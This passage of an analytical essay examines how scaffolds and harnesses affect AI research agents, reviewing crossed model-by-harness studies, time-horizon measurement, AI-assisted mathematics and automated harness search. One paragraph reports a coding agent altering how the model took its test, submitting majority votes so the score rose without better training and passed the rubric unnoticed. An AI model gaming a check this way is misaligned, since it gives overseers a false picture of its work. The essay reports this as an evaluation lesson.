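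ALIFE 2026 accepted the resulting paper for a talk. One reviewer recommended a strong accept, another a weak accept and the third a weak reject. Before submission, people had added 664 words to the system's draft, about 18% of its length, and deleted 405. Such edits can matter more than their length suggests. After adding a proper statistical analysis, they changed the claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the usual one to say that it "performs on par with" it. They also removed citations that did not support the text and cited the original work on error diffusion, which the draft had omitted. After acceptance they added another 1,329 words, mostly to clarify points the reviewers had raised.

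For the ablations, the system worked on a task that does have an automatic score, improving a program that trains a small model to solve mathematics problems. Lange and colleagues repeated each arrangement three times:

- **Number of workers:** two workers matched the best score of one in less than half the time. Four did no better than two, perhaps because they pursued similar ideas.
- **Shared memory:** cutting off communication between two workers slowed the search and left a wider gap between them. The final scores were not significantly different.
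- **Coding agent:** Kimi K3 in a harness called Pi did about as well as Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and cost 75% less. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex followed its instructions so literally that it never adjusted the settings of a new method, and this held it back.

Lange and colleagues conclude that reliable autonomous research depends on the orchestration as well as the model. Their results support this more clearly for speed than for quality. They report no results without the rubrics, so the study can't show how much the rubrics contributed.

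The coding-agent test showed how a rubric can fail. In two of the three Kimi K3 runs, the agent changed how the model took the test, letting it submit a majority vote among several answers. This raised the score without improving the training. Nobody had written a rule against the change, so it passed both the rubric and the scoring program, and people found it only when they read the code afterwards. A rubric lets people apply their judgement to work they can't watch, but only for the problems they foresaw when writing it.

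### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Kapoor also worked on the study in which agents failed at two open-ended research projects.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most of the recent AI discoveries have come in fields where checking is relatively fast, such as mathematics. The Kosmos results fit this pattern, because accuracy fell sharply where the work moved from analysis to interpretation. So does *The Agentic Scientist*, whose most impressive unassisted results came from tasks with a score. In one task, the system improved a method for storing documents in a model's weights. It raised accuracy from at most 51.7% to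 98.0% by making the model choose which part of the document to use based on the question.

These cases are better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. To measure growth, researchers would need to give older and newer models the same open-ended tasks. Lange and colleagues came closest, running 70 research projects on five tasks with 14 combinations of model and harness. Papers by newer models generally got higher marks, which suggests that models are improving at open-ended work as well. But the marks came from another language model, and all five tasks had an automatic score for the experiments. A project's rank on that score accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in its paper's rank, so the marks also reflected other things, which may have been better science or just better writing.

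Sakana AI's two accepted papers can't settle the question either. Its previous system wrote a paper that passed peer review in 2025 without human edits, but at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. The error diffusion paper got into a conference's main program, but people helped throughout. A fairer comparison would be to repeat the Kosmos test with a newer model and see whether synthesis had improved as much as data analysis.

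Part of the gap may also reflect how long results take to confirm. Lean can confirm a proof within minutes or hours, but finding out whether ripasudil helps people with macular degeneration will take clinical trials. Even if models improved equally at both kinds of work, confirmed results would accumulate much faster in mathematics, and for some years this would look like a widening gap in ability.

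## How much of a result belongs to the scaffold

In the tests of The Agentic Scientist, Kimi K3 in one harness did about as well as Opus 4.7 in another. Both the model and the harness differed, so the comparison can't show whether Kimi is as good a researcher as Opus or whether its harness made up the difference. Many claims about research agents have this problem. A company announces a result from a new model in a new scaffold, and nobody tries the old model in the new scaffold or the new model in the old one.

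Guo and colleagues ask whether the model, the harness or "the coupling between them" limits an agent's performance. If the coupling does, a scaffold's contribution depends on the model inside it and can't be described by a single number.

### The crossed design

A fair test runs every model in every scaffold. Each combination gets the same tasks, tools and budget, and the researchers repeat the runs because an agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. They can then split each score into parts:

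score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + combination effect + luck

The model effect is how far a model's average across all the scaffolds lies above or below the overall average. The scaffold effect is the same difference for a scaffold's average across all the models. The combination effect, or interaction, is what a particular pairing of model and scaffold adds or loses beyond those two effects. Without repeated runs, this effect is hard to distinguish from luck.

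Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Plain loop | Planning scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 70 | 55 | 62.5 |
| Average | 55 | 57.5 | 56.25 |

The planning scaffold raises model A's score by 20 points and lowers model B's by 15, so the average gain of 2.5 points is far from the change in either model. In the plain loop, model A would score 48.75 if its model effect (−6.25) and the loop's effect (−1.25) were simply added to the overall mean of 56.25. It actually scores 40, and the difference of −8.75 is the combination effect.

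In a table this small, each kind of effect has the same size in all four cells, so its share of the variation is proportional to the square of that size. The combination accounts for 65% of the variation, the model for 33% and the scaffold for 1%. A researcher could correctly report that the scaffold explains 1% of the variation. Readers would probably conclude that the choice of scaffold hardly matters, even though it decides which model wins in this example.

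### When the ranking depends on the harness

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, crossed five models with four harnesses on three benchmarks. They also ran Claude and GPT in their makers' own harnesses, which brought the total to 66 configurations. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 63, on a version of Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen |
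|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Claude beats GPT in OpenHands and loses to it in the other three harnesses. But only one run per task counted, and Claude's lead of five tasks is less than one standard error, so it could easily be luck. GPT's lead of 19 tasks in Pi is about three and a half standard errors. The gap between the two models shifts by 24 tasks between OpenHands and Pi, which is hard to attribute to chance. On a second benchmark, of 120 general terminal tasks, Claude again leads in OpenHands, by 4 points, and trails in Pi, by 7.

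Li and colleagues read a sample of the agents' records to find out why. In 180 of 192 cases the model responded to a failure on its own initiative, so the outcome depended mostly on whether the harness reported the failure in a form the model could use. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs ended up stuck on a command that never returned. GPT sets its own limits on most commands, so it needed a default less. OpenHands stops a run after the same action fails repeatedly. It stopped 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi was resending an edit command without the text to insert. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks.

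*When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that models did not reliably perform best in their own developer's harness. Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench it solved five fewer tasks there than in OpenHands. GPT never scored highest in OpenAI's Codex. The paper also finds that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark, and that opposite effects can cancel out in the overall average.

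### When the scaffold explains almost nothing

Another study seems to contradict this. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on simulated problems from eight areas of science, such as running molecular simulations and identifying the ions in a solution. There were more than 25,000 runs in all. They measured each model's knowledge and reasoning in each area with separate quizzes, then used a statistical model to estimate what predicted success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the type and breadth of the problem for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

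The two studies conflict less than their headline claims suggest. Splitting the variation in the Terminal-Bench table above the same way as in the invented one attributes 88% to the model, 10% to the combination of model and harness, and only 2% to the harness. Even so, the ranking at the top depends on the harness.

The model's share is so large partly because the models differ so much. DeepSeek solved between two and six tasks in every harness, and no harness brought it level with the other models. Without Kimi and DeepSeek, the model accounts for 48% of the variation, the harness for 11% and the combination of model and harness for 41%. Perhaps as much as half of that 41% is luck, since each task had only one scored run. Still, the shares changed even though the harnesses stayed the same. Each share depends on which models and scaffolds a study includes, so a researcher can raise the model's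 share by adding a very weak model.

Ríos-García and colleagues compared GPT-4o, from 2024, with the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model, GPT-OSS. But their two scaffolds were both simple loops that differed mainly in how the model called its tools. The comparison therefore can't show what a proof checker or a shared record of failed ideas would add.

They did try one much stronger form of help, giving an agent part of the record of an earlier successful run to start from. One or two of the earlier steps improved its results on routine computational work, but on problems that required forming and testing hypotheses, it improved only when it received nearly the whole solution. This is better evidence for their view that scaffolds can't repair weak scientific reasoning, though giving an agent part of a solution is quite different from enforcing a check, and none of the models is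 current.

*RIFT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a check with models from late 2026. In this benchmark, agents must turn one photograph of a room into a working 3D simulation. The researchers ran three models in their makers' harnesses, in Claude Code and in a minimal loop with a single tool. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Maker's harness | Claude Code | Minimal loop |
|---|---|---|---|
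| GPT-6 Astra | 39.7 | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.6 | 27.9 | 25.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 20.2 | 18.0 | 22.4 |

Claude Code raised the scores of two models and lowered the third's, but the ranking of the three was the same in every harness. GPT always led the other two by at least 14 points, and changing the harness moved no model's score by more than about five. Claude Opus 5.5 ran only in Claude Code, where it scored 56.1 and beat GPT, so the two can be compared fairly only in that harness.

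### Equal limits and unequal spending

The largest effect on a research-like task comes from *AUTOLAB*, by Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026). Their benchmark gives an agent a few hours to improve a program that works but performs poorly. A score of 0 means no improvement, and on most tasks 0.5 matches a solution written by a person. To compare harnesses, they ran four models in three harnesses on 25 tasks, three times each.

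Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in a lean harness called pi-mono and 0.64 in mini-swe-agent. GPT-5.4 scored 0.50 in pi-mono, while the other three models scored between 0.21 and 0.27. Compared with the benchmark's default harness, mini-swe-agent raised the scores of two less capable models by 0.13 and 0.20 and lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.03.

Xu and colleagues had rewritten the instructions in mini-swe-agent because the originals let models submit too early. The new instructions told the agent not to submit its first working solution, but to keep optimizing until it had used a good part of its budget or reached the reference score. Across the whole benchmark, the best predictor of a high score was how persistently an agent measured and edited, not the quality of its first attempt. The harness therefore prompted the behavior most associated with high scores. Xu and colleagues did not run the original instructions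 for comparison, so some of the 0.43 may come from other differences between the harnesses.

Persistence also costs money. An average attempt by Kimi cost $0.40 in pi-mono and $2.05 in mini-swe-agent, about five times as much. The time limit was the same, so the comparison was fair in one sense, and a scaffold that gets a model to use the time it has is useful. But to show that it also makes better use of each dollar, researchers would have to compare scores at equal spending.

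More spending doesn't always help. In the Terminal-Bench results, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the tasks in Pi at $4.66 per task, and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task.

### Weak baselines

A scaffold also looks better when it is compared with a poor one. The widely quoted figure of 28 points comes from Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). Starace registered his predictions in advance and ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and running code. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted all 139 questions three times. The first scaffold, ReAct, is the basic agent loop. The second assigns planning, acting and rating to separate roles, and the third has the model write a complete plan before it uses any tools.

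On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly in ReAct and 84% in the scaffold with three roles. These figures exclude runs that failed because of a bug in handling web pages, which mostly affected the two structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. Starace considers 28 points the corrected figure, but it may be somewhat too high if the bug mostly affected questions that required difficult web pages.

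ReAct also had different tools. It used a web browser, while the two structured scaffolds had the same search tool and text editor. For Opus, the structured scaffolds had almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct, so much of the 28 points may have come from the tools rather than the planning.

With identical tools, structure still made a difference for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86% of the harder questions when it planned first and 75% with the three roles. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, did much worse on the easier questions when it had to plan first. GPT-5.5's score varied by only about five points across the three scaffolds. The effect of the scaffold differed between models, and chance alone would produce differences this large less than once in 10,000 times. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. That was true of the three Anthropic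 models on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus gained the most.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, compared their harness for models small enough to run on a laptop with three open harnesses, using four models and 18 tasks. Mingbird's lead over the best rival was largest with the smallest model, where it scored 0.82 out of 1 and the rival scored 0.27. With the three larger models, the lead was between 0.05 and 0.13.

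The rivals usually lost by stopping early rather than by giving wrong answers. With the smallest model, 53 of their 54 runs stopped within two minutes, though they had at least 90. Their designers had built them for large models that can decide when the work is finished. Mingbird checks whether the required files exist and work, and doesn't let the model stop until they do. Turning off five of its six end-of-task checks lowered the score by 0.15, which Wang and Huang estimate is between 12% and 45% of Mingbird's lead with the smallest model. They can't say which parts of the harness produced the rest.

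### Whole research systems

In *YouRA*, Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) tested something closer to whole research projects than speeding up a program. Their agent system, also called YouRA, keeps its hypotheses, results and failures in structured files, and a separate controller reads the files to decide whether to repair an experiment, redesign the hypothesis or start again. They compared it with two other systems, MLR-Agent and Sakana AI's AI Scientist V2. Each system wrote papers on ten machine learning topics with each of three Anthropic models, and four judges scored the papers from 1 to 10.

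| System | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Agent | 3.10 | 3.62 | 4.42 |
| AI Scientist V2 | 3.62 | 4.28 | 3.88 |
| YouRA | 4.20 | 4.45 | 5.05 |

Here the scaffold accounts for 44% of the variation, the model for 37%, and the combination of the two, including luck, for 18%. The scaffold's share is about 30 times as large as in the study of simulated science problems. One would expect this, because the comparison covers three fairly similar models, all from the same company, in three elaborate and quite different scaffolds.

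YouRA's lead of 0.17 over AI Scientist V2 with Opus 4.5 is very weak evidence that it is the better system, because the comparison covered only ten topics and scores varied a lot between them. Woo and colleagues were also testing their own system. When they removed each of its four main parts in turn, the score fell significantly every time, but they could not tell which part mattered most.

These results can support opposite claims about whether newer models need scaffolding less, depending on which rival is the baseline. YouRA's lead over MLR-Agent shrank from 1.10 with Sonnet 4.5 to 0.63 with Sonnet 4.6, which could mean that the newer model needed YouRA's structure less. But YouRA's lead over AI Scientist V2 doubled, from 0.58 to 1.17.

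Crossed tests of longer projects are rare, probably in part because of cost. Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their agents $3,000 to spend on model calls. At that budget, running every pairing of three models and three scaffolds three times would take 27 runs and $81,000 for a single research question, not counting the cost of computers or of experts to read the 27 papers.

### Time horizons

Forecasts of AI progress often rely on a measure called the time horizon, so it matters whether the scaffold affects it too. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, and the agent is usually several times faster.

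METR pays skilled people to do most of its more than 100 software tasks and times them. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The number *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, *h* was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

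METR has mostly used two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. At each step, Triframe asks the model for advice and several possible actions, has it rate the actions, and carries out the highest-rated one. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's setup is "almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex", and that METR's chart therefore misses progress from better scaffolds.

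METR (2026) compared scaffolds on two models and found no clear difference. When it recalculated the results from many random redraws of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them for Opus 4.5. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe, METR's own scaffold, but isn't statistically significant. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. One possible reason Claude Code and Codex showed no advantage is that companies build them for people who check in as the agent works. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply.

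This was a good test of the objection, but not a full crossed design. METR compared each company's harness with just one general scaffold, pairing Claude Code with ReAct on Opus and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. Preliminary measurements suggested that each was the better general scaffold for that model, so the result gives no reason to think that any simple loop would have done as well.

Time horizons are also too imprecise to reveal a modest effect. Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. With an interval that wide, a scaffold could double a model's time horizon undetected. METR's (2026) move to new software and a larger set of tasks in January also made little visible difference, since its new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old intervals.

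### Testing what a model can do

A model that fails a test has failed in one particular scaffold, and it might do better in another. Starace cites an earlier study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with a basic scaffold and 62% with a better one. In a safety test, relying on the lower number could be dangerous. A company might conclude that its model can't carry out a cyberattack because the model kept crashing in a bad scaffold, but an attacker with a better one may get the attack to work.

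The opposite mistake is to adapt the scaffold to the test. On two of Mingbird's 18 tasks, the harness ran the same test file as the scorer, so the model could see what it still had to fix. When Wang and Huang switched this check off for the smallest model, its score on one of these tasks fell from 1.0 to 0.57. They had also used one of the 18 tasks to develop a rule against repeated actions. They disclosed both problems and ran a new comparison on 18 tasks they hadn't used in development. Mingbird still won by 0.85 to 0.33, so its lead wasn't just a product of tuning.

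Trying many scaffolds and reporting the best score can inflate the result even if nobody tunes anything, just as lucky reruns did in Epoch's test. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 63 tasks, the highest score from four equally good scaffolds will be about six percentage points too high on average.

METR's procedure guards against both mistakes. Testers choose a scaffold and fix faults on a small set of development tasks, then measure the model on a separate, larger set. They should also report how much the agent spent and how much direction the scaffold gave. They could use Kang and colleagues' ladder to describe the amount of direction.

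Comparing two models is harder, because putting both in the same scaffold favors whichever model it suits better. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra finishes 19 tasks ahead of Claude Opus 5 when both use Pi, but five behind when both use OpenHands. If each model uses the scaffold in which it did best, GPT-6 Astra leads by 38 to 36. Even that comparison would need a fresh set of tasks, since the same scores were used both to choose the scaffolds and to compare the models.

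## Whether stronger models still need the structure

Scaffolds go out of date as models improve. An engineer might add a rule because a model keeps stopping too early, but the rule is no longer needed once a new model doesn't stop early. Many developers expect better models to make most structure unnecessary in this way. If they are right, a research scaffold is only worth building when someone can't wait for the next model.

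### The bitter lesson

This expectation owes a lot to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped at first but later held back progress. The programs that eventually did best used general methods that kept improving as computing power got cheaper.

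A scaffold can contain this kind of knowledge too. If it makes a model list five hypotheses before every experiment, someone has decided that this is a good way to do research. Sutton's argument suggests that a model trained on the results of many research tasks will find a better way.

Training already moves some habits from the harness into the model's weights. Guo and colleagues describe how this can happen with planning and error recovery. Suppose developers reward a model only when it finishes a task of several hundred steps. Runs in which the model keeps notes and rechecks its work succeed more often, so training strengthens those habits, and nobody has to ask for them in a prompt.

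OpenAI has had success with general methods in mathematics. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the company's mathematics olympiad team says it preferred general reasoning techniques to tools built for mathematics. Three core researchers spent two months on the final sprint, though they relied on OpenAI's wider infrastructure. In May 2026, an internal model that OpenAI stressed was a general-purpose reasoning model disproved a long-standing belief about Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart.

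Developers have also found parts of the scaffolding they could remove. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Opus 4.5 didn't rush to finish the way Sonnet 4.5 had, so the context resets meant to prevent this were no longer needed.

Sutton's essay is more favorable to scaffolds than this suggests. It recommends two general methods, learning and search, and a loop like FunSearch's is a search. FunSearch's evaluator counts the points in a cap set without encoding any theory of how to build a large one. The bitter lesson is therefore a good argument against telling a model how to think, but not against using an evaluator to test what it produces.

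### Zhang's bet

Alex Zhang, one of the researchers behind recursive language models, predicts nearly the opposite. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (2026), he accepts that relying on larger neural networks has worked well since 2017, but he thinks existing networks are now "severely underutilized". He points out that "language model" used to mean any probabilistic function from text to text. That definition covers both a neural network and a program that takes in text, calls a network many times and returns an answer. The language models people use in the near future may therefore be what engineers now call scaffolds.

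Part of this is true by definition. Someone who sends a prompt to a company's service and gets back a proof can't tell whether one network wrote it in a single long run or a hidden program called a network a thousand times. But we can't settle by definition whether the next advances will come from better networks or better programs around them.

The claim that people underuse existing networks is easier to test. In *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) argue more strongly that models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities. If so, an existing model in a new scaffold should do things that only later models can do in a simple loop. Maestro provides some support, since it proved many more research theorems than ordinary coding agents using the same models. Zhang still expects the weights to change, and he is betting on training models to work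 recursively. He and Sutton's followers therefore disagree more about what people should train than about training itself.

A model also can't do some jobs internally, however good it is. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* argues that, for agents in general, the harness determines what an agent can perceive and how anyone verifies its work. A better model can better predict how an experiment will turn out, but someone still has to run the experiment to find out. A model can check its own proof, but it may overlook a mistake because it is checking with the same weights that produced it. Long projects also outgrow the context window, as the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem did.

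### Four results from 2026

If stronger models need less structure, the strongest models should need the least. Companies used unreleased models to get several of the year's biggest mathematical results, and have published at least some details of how they did it.

| Result | Model | Structure | Time or computing | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance on the Riemann zeta function (August) | Unreleased research version of Claude | 60 agents that checked the work | About 650 ideas failed | Set the original task, mostly gave encouragement, and examined the result |
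| Navier–Stokes problem (September) | Internal OpenAI model | Several groups of agents, with about 10,000 working at once in the successful group | 88 hours, then 17 hours in Lean | Unclear, and partly in dispute |
| Unique Games Conjecture (October) | Internal OpenAI model | One agent and one prompt for most results in the same release | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, on average | Posed about 4,000 problems |
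| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Claude | Close work with a mathematician, and Lean | About six weeks on the published timeline; computing power not disclosed | Found the direction that led to the proof |

*Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's account of the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. In that account, groups of agents worked on different versions of the problem, and Codex combined what they had learned. An intermediate result about the related Euler equations was also fed back into the search. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned whether his private Codex sessions with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, informed the work. If they did, people outside the project provided some of the direction.

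OpenAI used far less structure for most of the results it released in October, which included the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard many optimization problems are to solve, even approximately. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average time as three hours. It also links to the Navier–Stokes work for a description of the model, so both efforts probably used the same model or a close relative. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that a result cost between $100 and $1,000, which is too little for 10,000 agents.

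This is the best evidence that strong models can do without elaborate scaffolds, but it is weaker than it first appears because the 372 problems in the release were the successes among about 4,000 attempts. Trying that many problems and keeping those that yield a proof is itself a search with an evaluator, even if each attempt is simple. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each result took about 11 attempts' worth.

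OpenAI also put more work into at least one of its most impressive results, a proof about the Riemann zeta function. This function is closely connected to how the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis is that its important zeros all have a real part of 1/2. The October release includes a proof that none has a real part above 7/8. OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used much more than three hours of computing.

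A single prompt can also contain a lot of structure. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders can't tell how much instruction the others needed. When the company released the prompt behind a different proof, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was "scaffolding" to get the model to put in enough effort. The prompt included instructions to delegate work to as many as 64 agents in parallel.

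These cases suggest that a stronger model handles more problems with little structure, while its developers still add structure for the hardest ones. The cases don't prove that those problems needed it. Nobody has reported giving the Navier–Stokes problem to a single agent for as long as the 10,000 agents took.

### Who directed the Riemann proof?

Alpöge did much of his work on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him on how they divided it. Alpöge had been trying to combine two very different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he led the work to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he said, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

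One step Alpöge describes builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which handles a version of the hypothesis for polynomials instead of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots, counting repeats, so if every solution to a problem is a root repeated *m* times, there are at most *d*/*m* solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated roots by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Claude suggested imitating repeated roots with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, the chain would have √*X* links, or 1,000 for the primes up to a million. Alpöge presents this as the suggestion most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

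His own guidance doesn't count as structure under the rough test for scaffolding, because only someone who already had an important part of the idea could have given it. Since the direction came from an expert, the proof is poor evidence that a model can choose its own direction on a problem this hard, and no better evidence for scaffolds. The work also drew on another AI system's mathematics, since the published timeline begins on October 6 with a related OpenAI result that names Stepanov.

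The August advance involved less direction. Anthropic describes it as an unintended byproduct of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude went through about 650 failed ideas on the way, while people mostly encouraged it. That is much more persistence than the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues showed, and it supports the view that newer models need less help to keep going. But Claude didn't get the proof it had been asked for, whereas it did in November, when an expert chose the direction. The comparison is only suggestive, because the November effort could also draw on new results, and possibly on a better model and more computing.

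Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that computing power was central to the proof. According to the blog, Alpöge hasn't said how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the success came from expert direction and how much from a very large search.

### Letting a model write the harness

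Both sides of the debate might be partly right if models learn to build their own scaffolds. The structure would remain, but engineers would no longer have to design it by hand for every new model. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessFlow*, describe a system that searches for better harnesses while the model inside them stays the same:

1. The search starts from a benchmark's own simple agent. The system runs it five times on each of about 100 validation tasks and records the score.
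2. It picks one of the five best harnesses found so far.
3. A coding agent rewrites that harness. It can change any part of the code, read the results of every earlier attempt, and borrow from a library of common components.
4. The system tests the new harness on the same tasks and saves it with its score, even if it did worse than the old one.
5. After 15 attempts, the harness with the highest score goes on to a separate set of about 200 test tasks.

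The choice in step 2 balances two aims. Building on the best harness is sensible, but always doing so can trap the search in one design. The chance of picking harness *i* is

0.65 × *E*ᵢ + 0.35 × *U*ᵢ

where *E*ᵢ is larger for harnesses with high scores, and *U*ᵢ is larger for harnesses that the coding agent has seldom rewritten. *E*ᵢ is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ/τ), with *q*ᵢ the score and τ a number based on how noisy the scores are. *U*ᵢ is proportional to 1/(1 + *d*ᵢ), with *d*ᵢ the number of direct rewrites so far.

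Suppose harness A scores 72% after three rewrites, harness B scores 70% after none, and τ is 2 percentage points. A would have a 73% chance of selection based on score alone and a 20% chance based on neglect alone. The mixture gives A about 55% and B about 45%, so a slightly worse design is still selected regularly.

This mixture did better than either aim alone, with an average test score of 79.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 73.9% when the system considered only scores and 73.7% when it considered only neglect. The reported uncertainty covers variation across five test runs of each winning harness but not variation between searches, so some of the gap could reflect luck in what the coding agent wrote.

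Across all six benchmarks of coding, web tasks and other work with tools, the simple agents averaged 58.6% with GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from March 2026. HarnessFlow raised this to 69.5%. The best hand-built harness, Codex, reached 64.8%, and HarnessFlow's designs cost less than half as much to run, not counting the search.

Hong and colleagues also tested Meta-Harness, an earlier system by Lee and others in which a coding agent also rewrites whole harnesses. It refines its proposals using feedback from earlier runs but doesn't keep a tree of designs to choose its next starting point from. With the same coding agent and 15 attempts, it averaged 65.5%. Meta-Harness's lead over Codex is small, so most of HarnessFlow's advantage over hand-built harnesses came from how it organized the search.

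### The same harnesses with a stronger model

Hong and colleagues repeated three of the benchmarks with GPT-5.4, the larger version of the same model. They restarted both search systems with the larger model but left the hand-built harnesses unchanged. The table, calculated from their scores, shows how much each harness improved on the simple agent. Because the larger model had less room to improve, the table also shows what share of the gap to a perfect score each harness closed.

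| Harness | Gain with GPT-5.4 mini (points) | Gain with GPT-5.4 (points) | Distance closed with GPT-5.4 mini | Distance closed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.7 | 6.7 | 15% | 26% |
| OpenHands | 6.6 | 5.3 | 17% | 21% |
| Hermes | 9.3 | 5.2 | 24% | 20% |
| Codex | 10.5 | 4.2 | 27% | 16% |
| Meta-Harness | 11.3 | 7.5 | 29% | 29% |
| HarnessFlow | 16.1 | 9.4 | 42% | 36% |

Every harness except Claude Code added fewer points to the larger model's score than to the smaller one's, as expected from the bitter lesson. That pattern disappears when the gains are measured by the distance closed. On that measure, two harnesses became more useful with the larger model, three became less useful, and Meta-Harness stayed the same. A researcher could therefore support the claim that strong models outgrow their scaffolds by reporting only the points, or the opposite claim by reporting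 only Claude Code.

Some large differences also disappear in the averages. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score by 7 points compared with the simple agent, while Claude Code raised it by 5. With the small model, both harnesses had scored within about a point of the simple agent. So a harness that makes little difference to a weaker model can either hurt or help a stronger one.

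The comparison covers two sizes of one model, neither among the strongest of late 2026, so it can't show what happens over several generations. It does show that "stronger models need less structure" is too simple, even for ordinary tasks with a clear score.

### Is it still guidance?

If a model makes a plan and follows it, people would normally say that the model planned its work. A harness like HarnessFlow's is different because it is a program that runs whether or not the model inside would have chosen to follow it. It is closer to the binding rules in the data curation study than to the ones the agent could ignore. The model working inside the finished harness also has no part in choosing it, so for that model the help comes from outside, as it would if an engineer had written the code.

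The source of the direction is less obvious. HarnessFlow's coding agent wrote the changes, but validation scores determined which were kept. When Fable 5 tried to improve the scaffold used by Kirgis and colleagues, it missed the main problems. HarnessFlow's agent had 15 attempts and could learn from hundreds of task runs for each design. The two cases also used different models, but the contrast suggests that a model can write useful structure when something measures how well that structure works.

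People still supplied the benchmark, the search rule and the library of components. The library mattered little. On the three benchmarks where Hong and colleagues searched without it, the average gain over the simple agent fell from 10.3 points to 8.6. The benchmark is harder to remove because the search couldn't choose a winner without it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method applies only to tasks with an automatic grader, so it can't yet design a scaffold for research without a score, where models have the most trouble directing themselves.

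A model that writes its own harness therefore still gets guidance, though much less of it comes from people. This also changes what it means for the model to work alone. If an agent receives only a terminal and a benchmark and builds everything else itself, the benchmark is the part of the scaffolding that it couldn't have built.

### Which parts last

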